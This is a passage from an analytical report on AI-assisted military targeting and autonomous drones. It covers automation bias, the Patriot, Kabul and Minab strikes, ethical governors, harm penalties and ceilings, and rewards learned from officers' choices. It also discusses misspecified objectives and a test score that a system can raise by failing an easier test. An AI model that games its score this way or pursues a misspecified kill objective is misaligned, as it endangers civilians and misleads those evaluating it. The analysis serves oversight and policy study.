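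The finding is good news for armies, and the researchers describe it as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They think the cadets' training probably helps, but concede that they can't prove it. The cadets had scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the public, and took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. After controlling for attendance at West Point, measured knowledge of AI did not predict who followed bad advice, so something other than their lessons about AI may have protected the cadets.

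The cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. This can lead a reviewer to approve a wrong target, because the advice may be a warning that something is not a target.

Differences in training and in the chance to check the picture may explain why Holbrook's participants deferred to the machine so much more often than the cadets did, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say how much each contributed. In both, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. A drone operator typically sees the box and the label first, which could make it harder to form an independent view.

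### Several drones per operator

An operator with more drones has less time for each flag, and the queue grows faster than the number of drones. As an invented example, suppose that, on average, each drone raises a flag every five minutes and a review takes 20 seconds. Fifteen drones would take up all of one operator's time. In the simplest queueing model, in which flags arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average delay from flag to decision is the average review time divided by the share of time the operator is free.

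| Drones | Operator busy | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 30 seconds |
| 10 | 67% | 1 minute |
| 13 | 87% | 2.5 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 5 minutes |

A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about four kilometres in five minutes. An operator with 14 drones who cuts each review to 10 seconds reduces the average delay to about 19 seconds. Operators would be under strong pressure to shorten reviews this way, and a record of approvals would look the same whether or not they did.

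*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* argues that if software gives a quick list of targets to a fighter pilot who is supervising drones while flying, the pilot might overlook a civilian aircraft on it in the rush. This is an argument, not an experimental result. The studies of civilians and cadets tested one decision at a time, so they may understate the errors that someone watching a dozen screens would make.

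### Patriot and Aegis

The best-known deaths from trusting a machine's identification in combat involved hand-written rules, not learned targeting. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, another Patriot unit fired at what its system showed as a ballistic missile and killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

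The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found several causes, including a failure of the signal that should have identified the jet as friendly. It also found that Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado met those criteria, so in the terms used here, that part of the failure was misspecification. The person in the loop did not catch it, and the inquiry noted that crews had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

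In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of the operators' training and recommended more human control. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the campaign and that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very low error rate was likely to get someone killed.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. The Navy trained crews to treat people as the decision-makers and adjust the automation to the situation, whereas Army practice encouraged crews to defer to the automation. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because ships at sea face different air traffic from batteries beside a busy air corridor.

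The most famous counterexample also involves Aegis. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Navy's own investigation found that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. More human control would not have saved the airliner, because the crew made the error.

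### A human mistake in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, American forces killed ten civilians in Kabul with a missile from a drone that people flew and aimed. The dead were Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport, and analysts were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that might carry another bomb. They followed Ahmadi's Corolla for about eight hours and mistook the water containers he was loading for explosives.

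The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law of war and blamed errors in execution, poor communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. A child was visible in the video about two minutes before the strike, although the inspector general said this was easy to miss in real time.

The analysts had far more than 20 seconds to review the target, but the strike still killed the family. Each new stop on Ahmadi's route looked suspicious to people who already suspected him, so more hours of the same video added little independent evidence. Any comparison of a learned recogniser with human judgement must include human errors like this one. The inspector general recommended that a separate team challenge the identification before a strike.

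### The school in Minab

The most important recent case is from the 2026 war in Iran, although it involved cruise missiles and a fixed building rather than a drone. On 28 February, the first day of the American campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that they killed at least 156 people, 120 of them children.

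The building had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Just Security dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016, when a fence was added, the watchtowers were removed and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the building as military. Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly used those records to produce the coordinates without checking them against current images. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the military had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that outdated data was to blame.

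The software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American officials said they relied on it to identify top-priority targets, and that the campaign struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources in the internal review said Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. The sources described a process in which people made the decisions.

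The Chinese broadcaster CCTV, relaying American press reports in *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), adds that American analysts had noticed the change of use by 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main database. It also reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

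If that account is right, the staff made an error of omission, failing to act because no warning appeared. The West Point experiment could not test this form of automation bias because it measured only whether people followed wrong advice. The case is also an unusually clear example of correlated errors. Maven and the officers who reviewed its suggestions both relied on the same old label, so each could seem to confirm the other.

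A new check of a recent picture of the school, by a person or a program, would probably have been enough to catch the error. Better image recognition might not have helped, because nobody has reported that Maven misread a picture of the school. Maven did often misidentify objects, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Military Times. It was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time.

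*The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (The Decoder) reports that it is unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the school site. The pace of targeting only partly excuses any missed checks. At about 340 targets a day, spending an hour vetting each would take about 43 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The first days were probably busier, but much of the vetting could have been done before the war.

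Official inquiries have publicly established much less than these leaks suggest. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths, notes that by June the United States had not formally admitted harming civilians there, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 23 October the inquiry was still unpublished and had no release date, so what is known about Maven's part in the strike comes from anonymous officials.

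A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes that killed at least 178 civilians, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. That is consistent with the leaked account, in which officers aimed at the building because they had misidentified it. The mission's finding doesn't establish how much the software contributed to the misidentification.

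Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help if the new software compares old records with recent images. If it draws on the same database, it will repeat the error, and staff will have one more reason to expect a warning when a target is wrong.

### Operators who mean to hit civilians

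Everything so far assumes that the reviewer wants to spare civilians. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in and around Kherson amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. The attacks had killed almost 150 people since the previous July. Operators watching live video had followed pedestrians, cyclists and people in cars, and struck ambulances.

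Human operators fully controlled these drones and could see on video who was below. An operator who knowingly attacks civilians would approve all 495 false flags and might look for more. Requiring human approval does not protect the people of Kherson unless the operator's superiors punish such attacks, but the commission found that the attacks were part of an organised policy.

A machine might behave better than human operators if the people who set its objective wanted it to. Some defenders of autonomous weapons conclude that it would because it feels no hatred, but a command that tells its operators to hunt civilians could give a recogniser the same objective, without the risk that an operator might refuse.

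### What has improved review

The most direct evidence is about what reviewers know about the machine. West Point cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the advice came from a source described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when the source was described as still in testing. The comparison group switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Telling trained reviewers how well a system has been tested therefore seems to affect how far they trust it, as it should. For a drone, the description would also have to include where the tests took place.

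Reviewers can also become less vigilant when a system is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has correctly approved 170 tanks in a row may therefore be more likely to miss the error when the system identifies a bus as a tank.

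In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, measures that made people think before seeing the machine's answer reduced overtrust in an AI that helped them plan healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues cite this result and suggest trying the same measures for grave decisions, or showing the machine's advice only when someone asks for it. The size of the effect may not carry over to missile strikes, but hiding the AI's label for a few seconds is easy, and an army could test it on its own analysts in an afternoon.

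According to research summarised by Kahn and colleagues, explanations of an AI system's output can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The research supports designs that make people verify the output themselves.

Experimental support is much weaker for giving reviewers extra time and independent information. The case for independent information rests mainly on the arithmetic and on Minab, where the correction was in a database that nobody had connected. Kabul suggests that extra time helps little without new information.

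Whether operators would use their power to refuse is even harder to measure in a laboratory. Holbrook's participants and the West Point cadets faced no personal consequences for rejecting the machine's advice. These experiments can't show how often a junior operator would refuse when superiors are shouting for more targets, as one of Lavender's officers described. Armies could learn something about this from exercises in which they present recorded video of civilians as targets, at the pace operators face in war, and count how many the operators reject. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of bombs into X-ray images and recording how many the screeners catch.

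## Limits, penalties and learned preferences as repairs

A reviewer can stop a wrong strike, but the kill objective behind it stays the same, so the drone will probably propose another. Engineers and lawyers have therefore suggested ways to repair or contain the objective.

### Limits on area, time, number and class

The simplest repair keeps the objective unchanged and limits the damage it can do. Before launch, a commander can restrict the area, time, number of attacks and target class. The drone makes the same choices as before, but only within those limits.

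*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2025) treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment, the commander has to be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it. No commander could be sure of that for a city over a week, but one might be for a single stretch of road over ten minutes. The ICRC would also allow these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, a condition it restated in March (ICRC, 2026).

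Limits on area, time and number depend very little on the recogniser, because the drone only has to track its position, read a clock and count. They can still fail, for instance if false satellite signals lead the drone across its boundary.

A limit on target class is much weaker, because it depends on the recogniser's labels. A drone ordered to attack only tanks will attack whatever the model labels "tank". The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to attack utility trucks taken over by soldiers, which could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

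The ICRC would go further and prohibit weapons whose effects a user can't understand, predict and explain. It names weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples. A strict reading of this rule could ban most drones that use learned targeting, even with tight limits. The ICRC worries most about models that keep learning during an attack, and a model that stays fixed after testing seems easier to justify.

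### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* came out in 2009, proposed putting a checker between the software that suggests a strike and the weapon that carries it out. He called it an ethical governor, and he and two colleagues built a prototype in a simulator. It receives the proposed strike, a list of what the drone has perceived, and coded rules from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. It then runs through four checks:

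1. Is the drone certain enough about what the target is?
2. Would the strike break any prohibition? One is enough to stop it.
3. Does a rule of engagement require the strike? If none does, the drone holds fire.
4. Which weapon and release point would hit the target with the least harm, and is that harm acceptable for a target of this importance?

In one simulated mission, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, in a zone where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the strike because a cemetery counts as a cultural site. In another, enemy vehicles stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

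Each rule is a logical statement about things the drone has already recognised. The cemetery rule works only if the software has recorded that the target is near a cultural site. If the cemetery is missing from the map, the rule does not block the strike.

Suppose a drone proposes 50 strikes beside hospitals or schools, and its map and recogniser identify 80% of those buildings (these numbers are invented). A governor that never makes a logical mistake will block 40 of the strikes and let 10 through, because the system has not identified the buildings beside them. In Minab, the records listed the school as military, so a rule against attacking schools would not have stopped the missiles. The governor's design assumes that accurate target discrimination will become possible.

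*A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes an Australian tool, Athena AI, that looks for people and objects protected from attack. This is a sensible change of emphasis because it forces someone to label them. But the screen is empty both when there is no hospital and when the tool has missed one, and an operator may take this as clearance to attack.

Rules can also conflict. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) constructs variations on the trolley problem, a puzzle in which every choice harms someone, and proves that a machine facing them can't meet its own standards. A drone can usually avoid such conflicts by returning to base, but not if it must also protect, for example, friendly soldiers under fire from attackers beside a school.

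### A price on harm or a ceiling

A penalty puts civilian harm into the same sum as military effect. If M is the military effect of a mission, H is the civilian harm and E means the expected value, the drone maximises

E[M] − c × E[H]

A constraint keeps the two apart:

maximise E[M] subject to E[H] ≤ d

Suppose a mission offers four possible strikes, with invented values:

| Target | Military effect | Expected civilian deaths | Score at c = 3 | Score at c = 6 |
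|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 10 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| Fuel truck | 6 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Command post | 20 | 4.0 | 8.0 | −4.0 |
| Lone supply truck | 2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

With a penalty of 3 per death, all four strikes score above zero, so the drone carries out all of them, with 4.9 expected deaths. With a ceiling of one expected death, it skips the command post and carries out the other three, with 0.9 expected deaths. A penalty of 6 per death gives the same result as the ceiling.

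The penalty stops matching the ceiling when the mission changes. If the command post is worth 30 instead of 20, the strike scores 6 even at the higher penalty, and the drone attacks. A fixed penalty also lowers the score for each expected death without limiting the total. If the mission offers 20 fuel trucks like the one in the table, the penalty lets the drone attack all of them, for 10 expected deaths, while the ceiling would stop it after two.

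A common way to enforce a ceiling d on expected harm during training is to adjust the penalty automatically, raising it when simulated harm is above d and lowering it when harm is below. People then only have to choose d, which is probably an improvement because officers can argue about "one expected death per mission" more easily than about "six points per death".

However, harm below the ceiling does not lower the drone's score. The drone attacks the lone supply truck for a small gain because the expected harm stays under the limit. A ceiling on expected harm can also permit a 1% chance of killing 100 people, though designers can add a separate limit on the chance of a disaster. Like the penalty in the convoy example, the limit covers only the people whom the simulator or the sensors count.

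### Why no single ceiling expresses proportionality

The law prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The acceptable harm therefore depends on the advantage of each attack. A fixed ceiling of one civilian death would let the drone risk lives for a truck of almost no military value, yet forbid a strike on a command post that a commander might lawfully order. Raising the ceiling to four would permit that strike but would also let the drone kill four civilians for the truck.

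Pooling strikes makes this worse. Nine strikes that harm nobody and one that kills nine people average 0.9 deaths per strike. The ICRC says each unrelated strike must be proportionate on its own. If several strikes serve one larger attack, such as drone strikes on the radars of a single air-defence system, commanders may judge each strike's advantage in light of the whole. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, emphasise the attack as a whole, and there is a long-running dispute about how far that goes.

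The governor's prototype used a table of hypothetical values instead of a single ceiling. It allowed no collateral damage for targets at the lowest of five levels of military necessity, low damage at the second, medium at the third and fourth, and high at the fifth. A table is closer to the law than a single ceiling, but someone still has to assign the level, and the right level can change during the flight. For example, destroying a bridge may be very valuable while an enemy column is approaching it but worth little once the column has crossed.

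Attackers must also take feasible steps to reduce harm even when an attack is proportionate. A drone trained under a ceiling on harm gets no reward for going further below it. The governor's last check does better because it searches for the least harmful way to hit the target.

Another approach is to calculate the weights automatically. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, score an imaginary weapon on force protection, which stands for military advantage, and on proportionality. One scenario scores 15 and 4 on the two measures, and another scores 8 and 10. The weights come mainly from how much each measure varies in simulation:

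| Weighting method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation within the simulation | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference from the other measure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

The expert's input reverses the ranking, which Akay and colleagues take as a reason to include human judgement. The ranking changes once the weight on force protection drops below about 0.46, so small choices in the method could decide where an army uses the weapon. Akay and colleagues also say that casualties should get less weight if they are high in every scenario, because they then do little to separate the options. That makes sense for choosing between options, but it is a terrible way to decide whether to attack at all, which is a use they suggest for the method.

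### Learning a reward from choices

Instead of writing down a price for harm, designers can try to infer it from what people choose. They show people two outcomes, A and B, and ask which is better. A model gives each outcome a reward r, usually on the assumption that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the rewards are equal, people should choose A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 2, they should choose it about 88% of the time. Fitting works backwards from the choices, so if people choose A 80% of the time, its reward must be higher by about 1.4. Fitting finds the rewards that make the recorded choices as likely as possible, and the drone then trains to maximise the fitted reward. This can work well when people can recognise a better outcome but couldn't write a formula for it.

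Suppose officers make 1,000 comparisons, and only five involve a hospital or school. A fitted reward that ignores those buildings could be wrong about all five and still match 99.5% of the officers' choices.

The five comparisons are also weak evidence. Even if officers were willing to attack in 45% of such cases, all five answers would be to spare the building about 5% of the time. If four answers are to spare it and the fifth is a mistaken keypress, the fitted difference is only 1.4, and a military target worth two more points outweighs the hospital. If all five are to spare it, a larger difference always fits slightly better, so the result depends on the cap the engineers have put on the numbers.

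Collecting another 200 comparisons about hospitals would help a lot, but someone has to think of hospitals first, and that person might not think of a queue outside a bakery.

The formula also treats disagreement among officers as a weak preference. If 60% of officers are sure that A is right and 40% are equally sure of B, the fitted difference is about 0.4. The difference would be the same if every officer found the choice close and leaned slightly towards A.

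### In the Moment

DARPA's In the Moment programme starts from the premise that experts disagree. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, says it aims to build algorithms for battlefield triage that share the decision-making attributes of trusted people. The work has dealt with which casualties to treat, not whom to attack, although one of the programme's research teams lists rules of engagement among the method's possible applications.

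DARPA (2022) planned to give trusted people and an algorithm the same hard scenarios and compare their responses. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a dataset for this, in which each answer shows a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. Researchers then tune an AI system towards a particular person's profile and measure how closely the system matches it.

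The published results are modest. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a trial with 32 participants, a closer match between the AI and the person did not predict more trust in the AI's decisions. In a later study, a closer match predicted trust when the attribute was the priority people gave to saving as many lives as possible, but not when it was the priority they gave to survivors' quality of life. It predicted trust for both attributes after the researchers changed how they scored them, but rescoring the same data after a disappointing result gives weaker evidence than a new trial. The researchers also estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario, and the trials used far fewer.

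In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. How closely an AI matched participants had a correlation of 0.22 with how much they trusted it, so the match accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between the matched AI and an untuned one, they preferred to delegate to the matched AI 85% of the time.

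People may trust a system matched to them because it shares their mistakes. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), the programme's second phase, on cybersecurity, aims to raise the share of decisions people hand over to the system from 60% to 85%. For a weapon, that would be a bad goal unless the system's decisions were also better.

Cohn and colleagues found that the responses of their first ten participants, some of them laypeople, fell into distinct clusters. A civilian study outside the programme, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Application Provides Accurate Medical Triage Advice When Compared to Consensus*, reports how often experts disagreed. An emergency physician and a physician assistant agreed on 28 of 50 cases. Six other physicians then judged 26 cases on which the pair and a triage app had not all agreed, and were unanimous on nine. Choosing disputed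 cases lowers that figure, but it still shows a lot of disagreement among people with the same training.

### ASIMOV

ASIMOV, another DARPA programme, develops tests for autonomous systems instead of better objectives. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values* says the programme should let testers measure how ethically difficult a scenario is and how well a system behaves in it. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a 24-month programme in two phases. DARPA awarded one contract to Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025).

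*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant published test. DARPA funded the work, under a programme the paper does not name. The researchers broke five Pentagon principles for AI down into 135 things that a simulator can measure. They then sent a simulated drone to find targets such as a mobile radar, in 215 set-ups that varied the number of civilians and how close they were. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in easy scenarios, and Diller and colleagues conclude that it should not go where civilians are likely to be. Marking targets despite recognising the civilians nearby is what one would expect from a drone with good perception and a misspecified objective.

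The scoring also has a specification problem, because a system can score higher by failing a test. A system's score is the difficulty of the easiest test it passed. In the paper's example, a system that passes tests of difficulty 30 and 80 scores 30, while one that passes only the harder test scores 80. The failure does show in a separate confidence figure, which falls from 100% to 50%, but a buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the worse system.

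### Whose preferences count

McVay and colleagues measured, among other attributes, how far medics favour patients from their own unit. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment. An AI that copied a medic's strong preference for his own unit could therefore break the law while scoring well on alignment and perhaps winning the medic's trust.

For weapons, the preferences could come from drone crews, commanders, military lawyers or the public. DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent a key facet of ASIMOV. Such adherence would help with a drone that attacks ambulances against its commander's wishes, but not with a commander who wants a high body count. The people living under the drone have the most to lose but are unlikely to be among those making the comparisons.

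A model has implicit priorities even if nobody specifies them. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) found that capable models ranked emergency patients well, but by default they implicitly treated some errors as worse than others, and these weightings varied between models. Stating the priorities in ordinary language changed the models' behaviour consistently. An army that bought an off-the-shelf model for targeting might unknowingly get a weighting of errors that it didn't choose.

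Learned preferences seem most defensible for choosing among strikes that are already lawful, such as deciding which of two tanks to attack first, because agreement among most officers can't make a hospital a legitimate target.

### Holding fire when unsure

When its confidence falls in a middle range, a system that can abstain may look again, refer the decision to a person or hold fire, instead of attacking or ignoring a possible target. In the research paper *Cutting the Cord*, Trsek (2014), a US Air Force officer, suggests that commanders set a separate decision threshold for each type of target, though he accepts that a high threshold could make missions fail.

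In another invented example, a drone flags 20 vehicles. Twelve score above 0.95, and all of them are army trucks. The other eight consist of five army trucks and three civilian vehicles. With a working link, an operator can examine the doubtful eight. Without a link, the drone can attack all 20 and hit three civilian vehicles, or attack only the 12 and let five trucks escape. If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a miss, attacking the doubtful eight is as bad as 60 misses, while holding fire on them results in five.

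The drone should hold fire, but this lets almost a third of the trucks escape. An enemy who knows this will jam the link and paint more trucks in strange patterns. Lowering the threshold for firing in response would undo most of the benefit.

Abstention also does nothing about confident mistakes, such as an army ambulance that scores 0.97 as a truck because of its training labels.

For weapons that nobody can supervise, the ICRC wants a self-destruction or neutralisation mechanism, with a backup that deactivates the weapon. It adds that such a mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. The law may instead require another weapon that would let a person intervene and reduce civilian harm, if using it is feasible.

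### Could machines keep the law better than soldiers?

Arkin is convinced that robots could behave more ethically in war than human soldiers, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait for a better look where a frightened soldier would shoot. Trsek adds that people misapply their rules because of fatigue, fear, racism and a desire for retribution. He describes how two American F-15 pilots mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones in 1994 and killed all 26 people on board.

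Human soldiers sometimes set a low standard, as the Mekong Delta and Kherson show. But Trsek limits his case mainly to air combat and planned strikes on fixed targets, and says that machines were not ready to tell combatants from civilians. He also warns that an error in a machine's coded rules could have widespread effects. A soldier's misunderstanding usually doesn't spread beyond that soldier or unit.

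The ICRC doubts that a weapon working from a general target profile could recognise surrender reliably. States disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. Programmers would have to pick one meaning, and the weapon might then kill a soldier who meant the other.

Removing hatred from the decision also removes mercy. Trsek concedes that nobody can count the lives human kindness has saved and human cruelty has taken in past wars, so it may never be possible to quantify this part of the comparison. Arkin's claim also depends on armies choosing to install the restraints. He replied "you never really know" when Hyman asked whether the Pentagon would use his design.

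## How researchers and lawyers analyse these failures

Armies can't count on any repair to catch every faulty objective, so engineers also ask how much harm a weapon could do before somebody stops it. Paul Scharre, who had earlier led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, calls this the weapon's damage potential in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He says it depends on the weapon's armament, the kind of target, the speed of attack, the ammunition on board, the range, and how long people take to notice and correct a failure.

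### Attack rate, delay and ammunition

Scharre gives no formula, but for a single drone the main factors combine roughly like this:

wrongful attacks = attack rate × delay, up to the number of munitions on board

Suppose a drone with four missiles attacks a wrong target every ten minutes (all the numbers are invented). If its operator stops it after 20 minutes, it has made two wrongful attacks. If nobody notices for two hours, multiplying the rate by the delay gives 12 wrongful attacks, but the drone can make only four before it runs out of missiles. An operator who has to approve each strike, and who sees its result before approving the next, might stop the drone after the first.

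Many of the drones in Ukraine can attack only once, so the number of drones limits how many mistaken attacks they can make. Suppose a brigade launches 40 a day, and 5% of them attack an army ambulance because the training labels class it as a truck. That is two ambulances a day. If someone checks the wrecks every evening, the brigade can stop after the first two. If nobody notices the pattern for a week, the brigade will have hit 14. Scaleout's five software modules did not cover assessing the results of attacks, and in an army that also neglects this, the delay could be very long.

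Time in the air also matters. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose position its operator knows or can guess, while the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same flaw in their seekers, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to come across something it should not attack, and would search a much wider area.

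Copies of the same software also share its faults. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, each with a 1% chance of a serious fault. If the faults are independent, about ten drones will have one. If the fault is in a model that every drone runs, there is a 99% chance that no drone has it and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten either way, but most armies could cope with ten faulty drones, and fewer could cope with 1,000.

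Scharre thinks people are safer in this respect because thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to all make exactly the same mistake. That seems right for ordinary lapses, but it is less clear when people share a source of information, like the officers who reportedly relied on one outdated label in Minab.

### What counts as an unintended engagement

Scharre analyses the risk of unintended engagements, the Pentagon's category for force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The definition he quotes, from the 2012 directive, also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The category groups misidentification, misspecification and accidental firing by an operator, so it is more useful for counting failures than for explaining them.

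The definition of an unintended engagement refers to the law of war but doesn't match the legal categories. Scharre worries that an armed drone on patrol during a crisis could destroy a legitimate enemy target when nobody wanted to start shooting. That engagement would be unintended and could start a war, though the target might have been lawful. The Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson, by contrast, were intended but unlawful.

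### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that serious accidents are "normal" in systems whose parts interact in ways their operators can't foresee, and in which one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. An accident may be unlikely on any given day, but over a long enough period it becomes inevitable.

Scharre's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In his account, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Another valve opened to release pressure and stuck open. This all took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

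In 2016, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) applied Perrow's normal accident theory to weapons in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. The paper compares it with high-reliability theory, a more optimistic school whose proponents cite aircraft carriers and air traffic control as proof that good organisations can run dangerous technology with few accidents. The two schools disagree about backups, for example. Suppose an army adds a second recogniser to its drones, and the drone attacks only if both agree. An optimist would expect fewer wrongful attacks. Perrow would expect crews to relax because they have a backup, and would ask what happens when the two programs interact in a way nobody tested. If engineers trained both on the same images, the second might also add very little protection.

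The paper also points out that safety competes with other aims. A commander might value radio silence more than the ability to monitor a drone and shut it down, and wouldn't want the drone to be so predictable that the enemy could learn to counter it. High-reliability theory assumes that safety is the top priority, which it often won't be in a war.

Normal-accident theory predicts that accidents will happen, but not how often. An army that accepted the theory would still not know whether to expect one wrongful attack in a hundred missions or in a million. The theory also fits some failures better than others. A scout drone, an attack drone, a ranking program and a jammed link could combine in a way nobody foresaw. But a drone that attacks ambulances because someone labelled them as trucks involves no surprising interaction, and an engineer who read the labelling rules could have predicted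 it. Calling such an attack a normal accident would understate people's responsibility for it.

### Data and opacity

In a later UNIDIR report, *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) argues that the complete, relevant and accurate data autonomous systems need are hard to collect in war, so the systems may not perform in use as they did in tests. Some failures will therefore be inevitable, but nobody will be able to predict what they are.

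In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) examines what it means for military AI to be predictable and understandable. A system can be one without being the other. Suppose a recogniser finds every tank in a muddy test area. It is predictable there, but if nobody knows whether it identifies tanks by the gun barrel or by the churned ground around the tracks, nobody can say what it will do on a tarmac road.

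The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a self-driving vehicle's vision software has learned to stop for a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. The vehicle would stop correctly at every stop sign, so testing it only on stop signs would not reveal the fault.

### Hazard analysis of one control loop

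Engineers who can't see inside a model can still analyse the commands and information that pass between it and the people around it. The guidebook recommends a method called system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps:

1. Decide which losses matter, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what information comes back.
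3. Look for commands that would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

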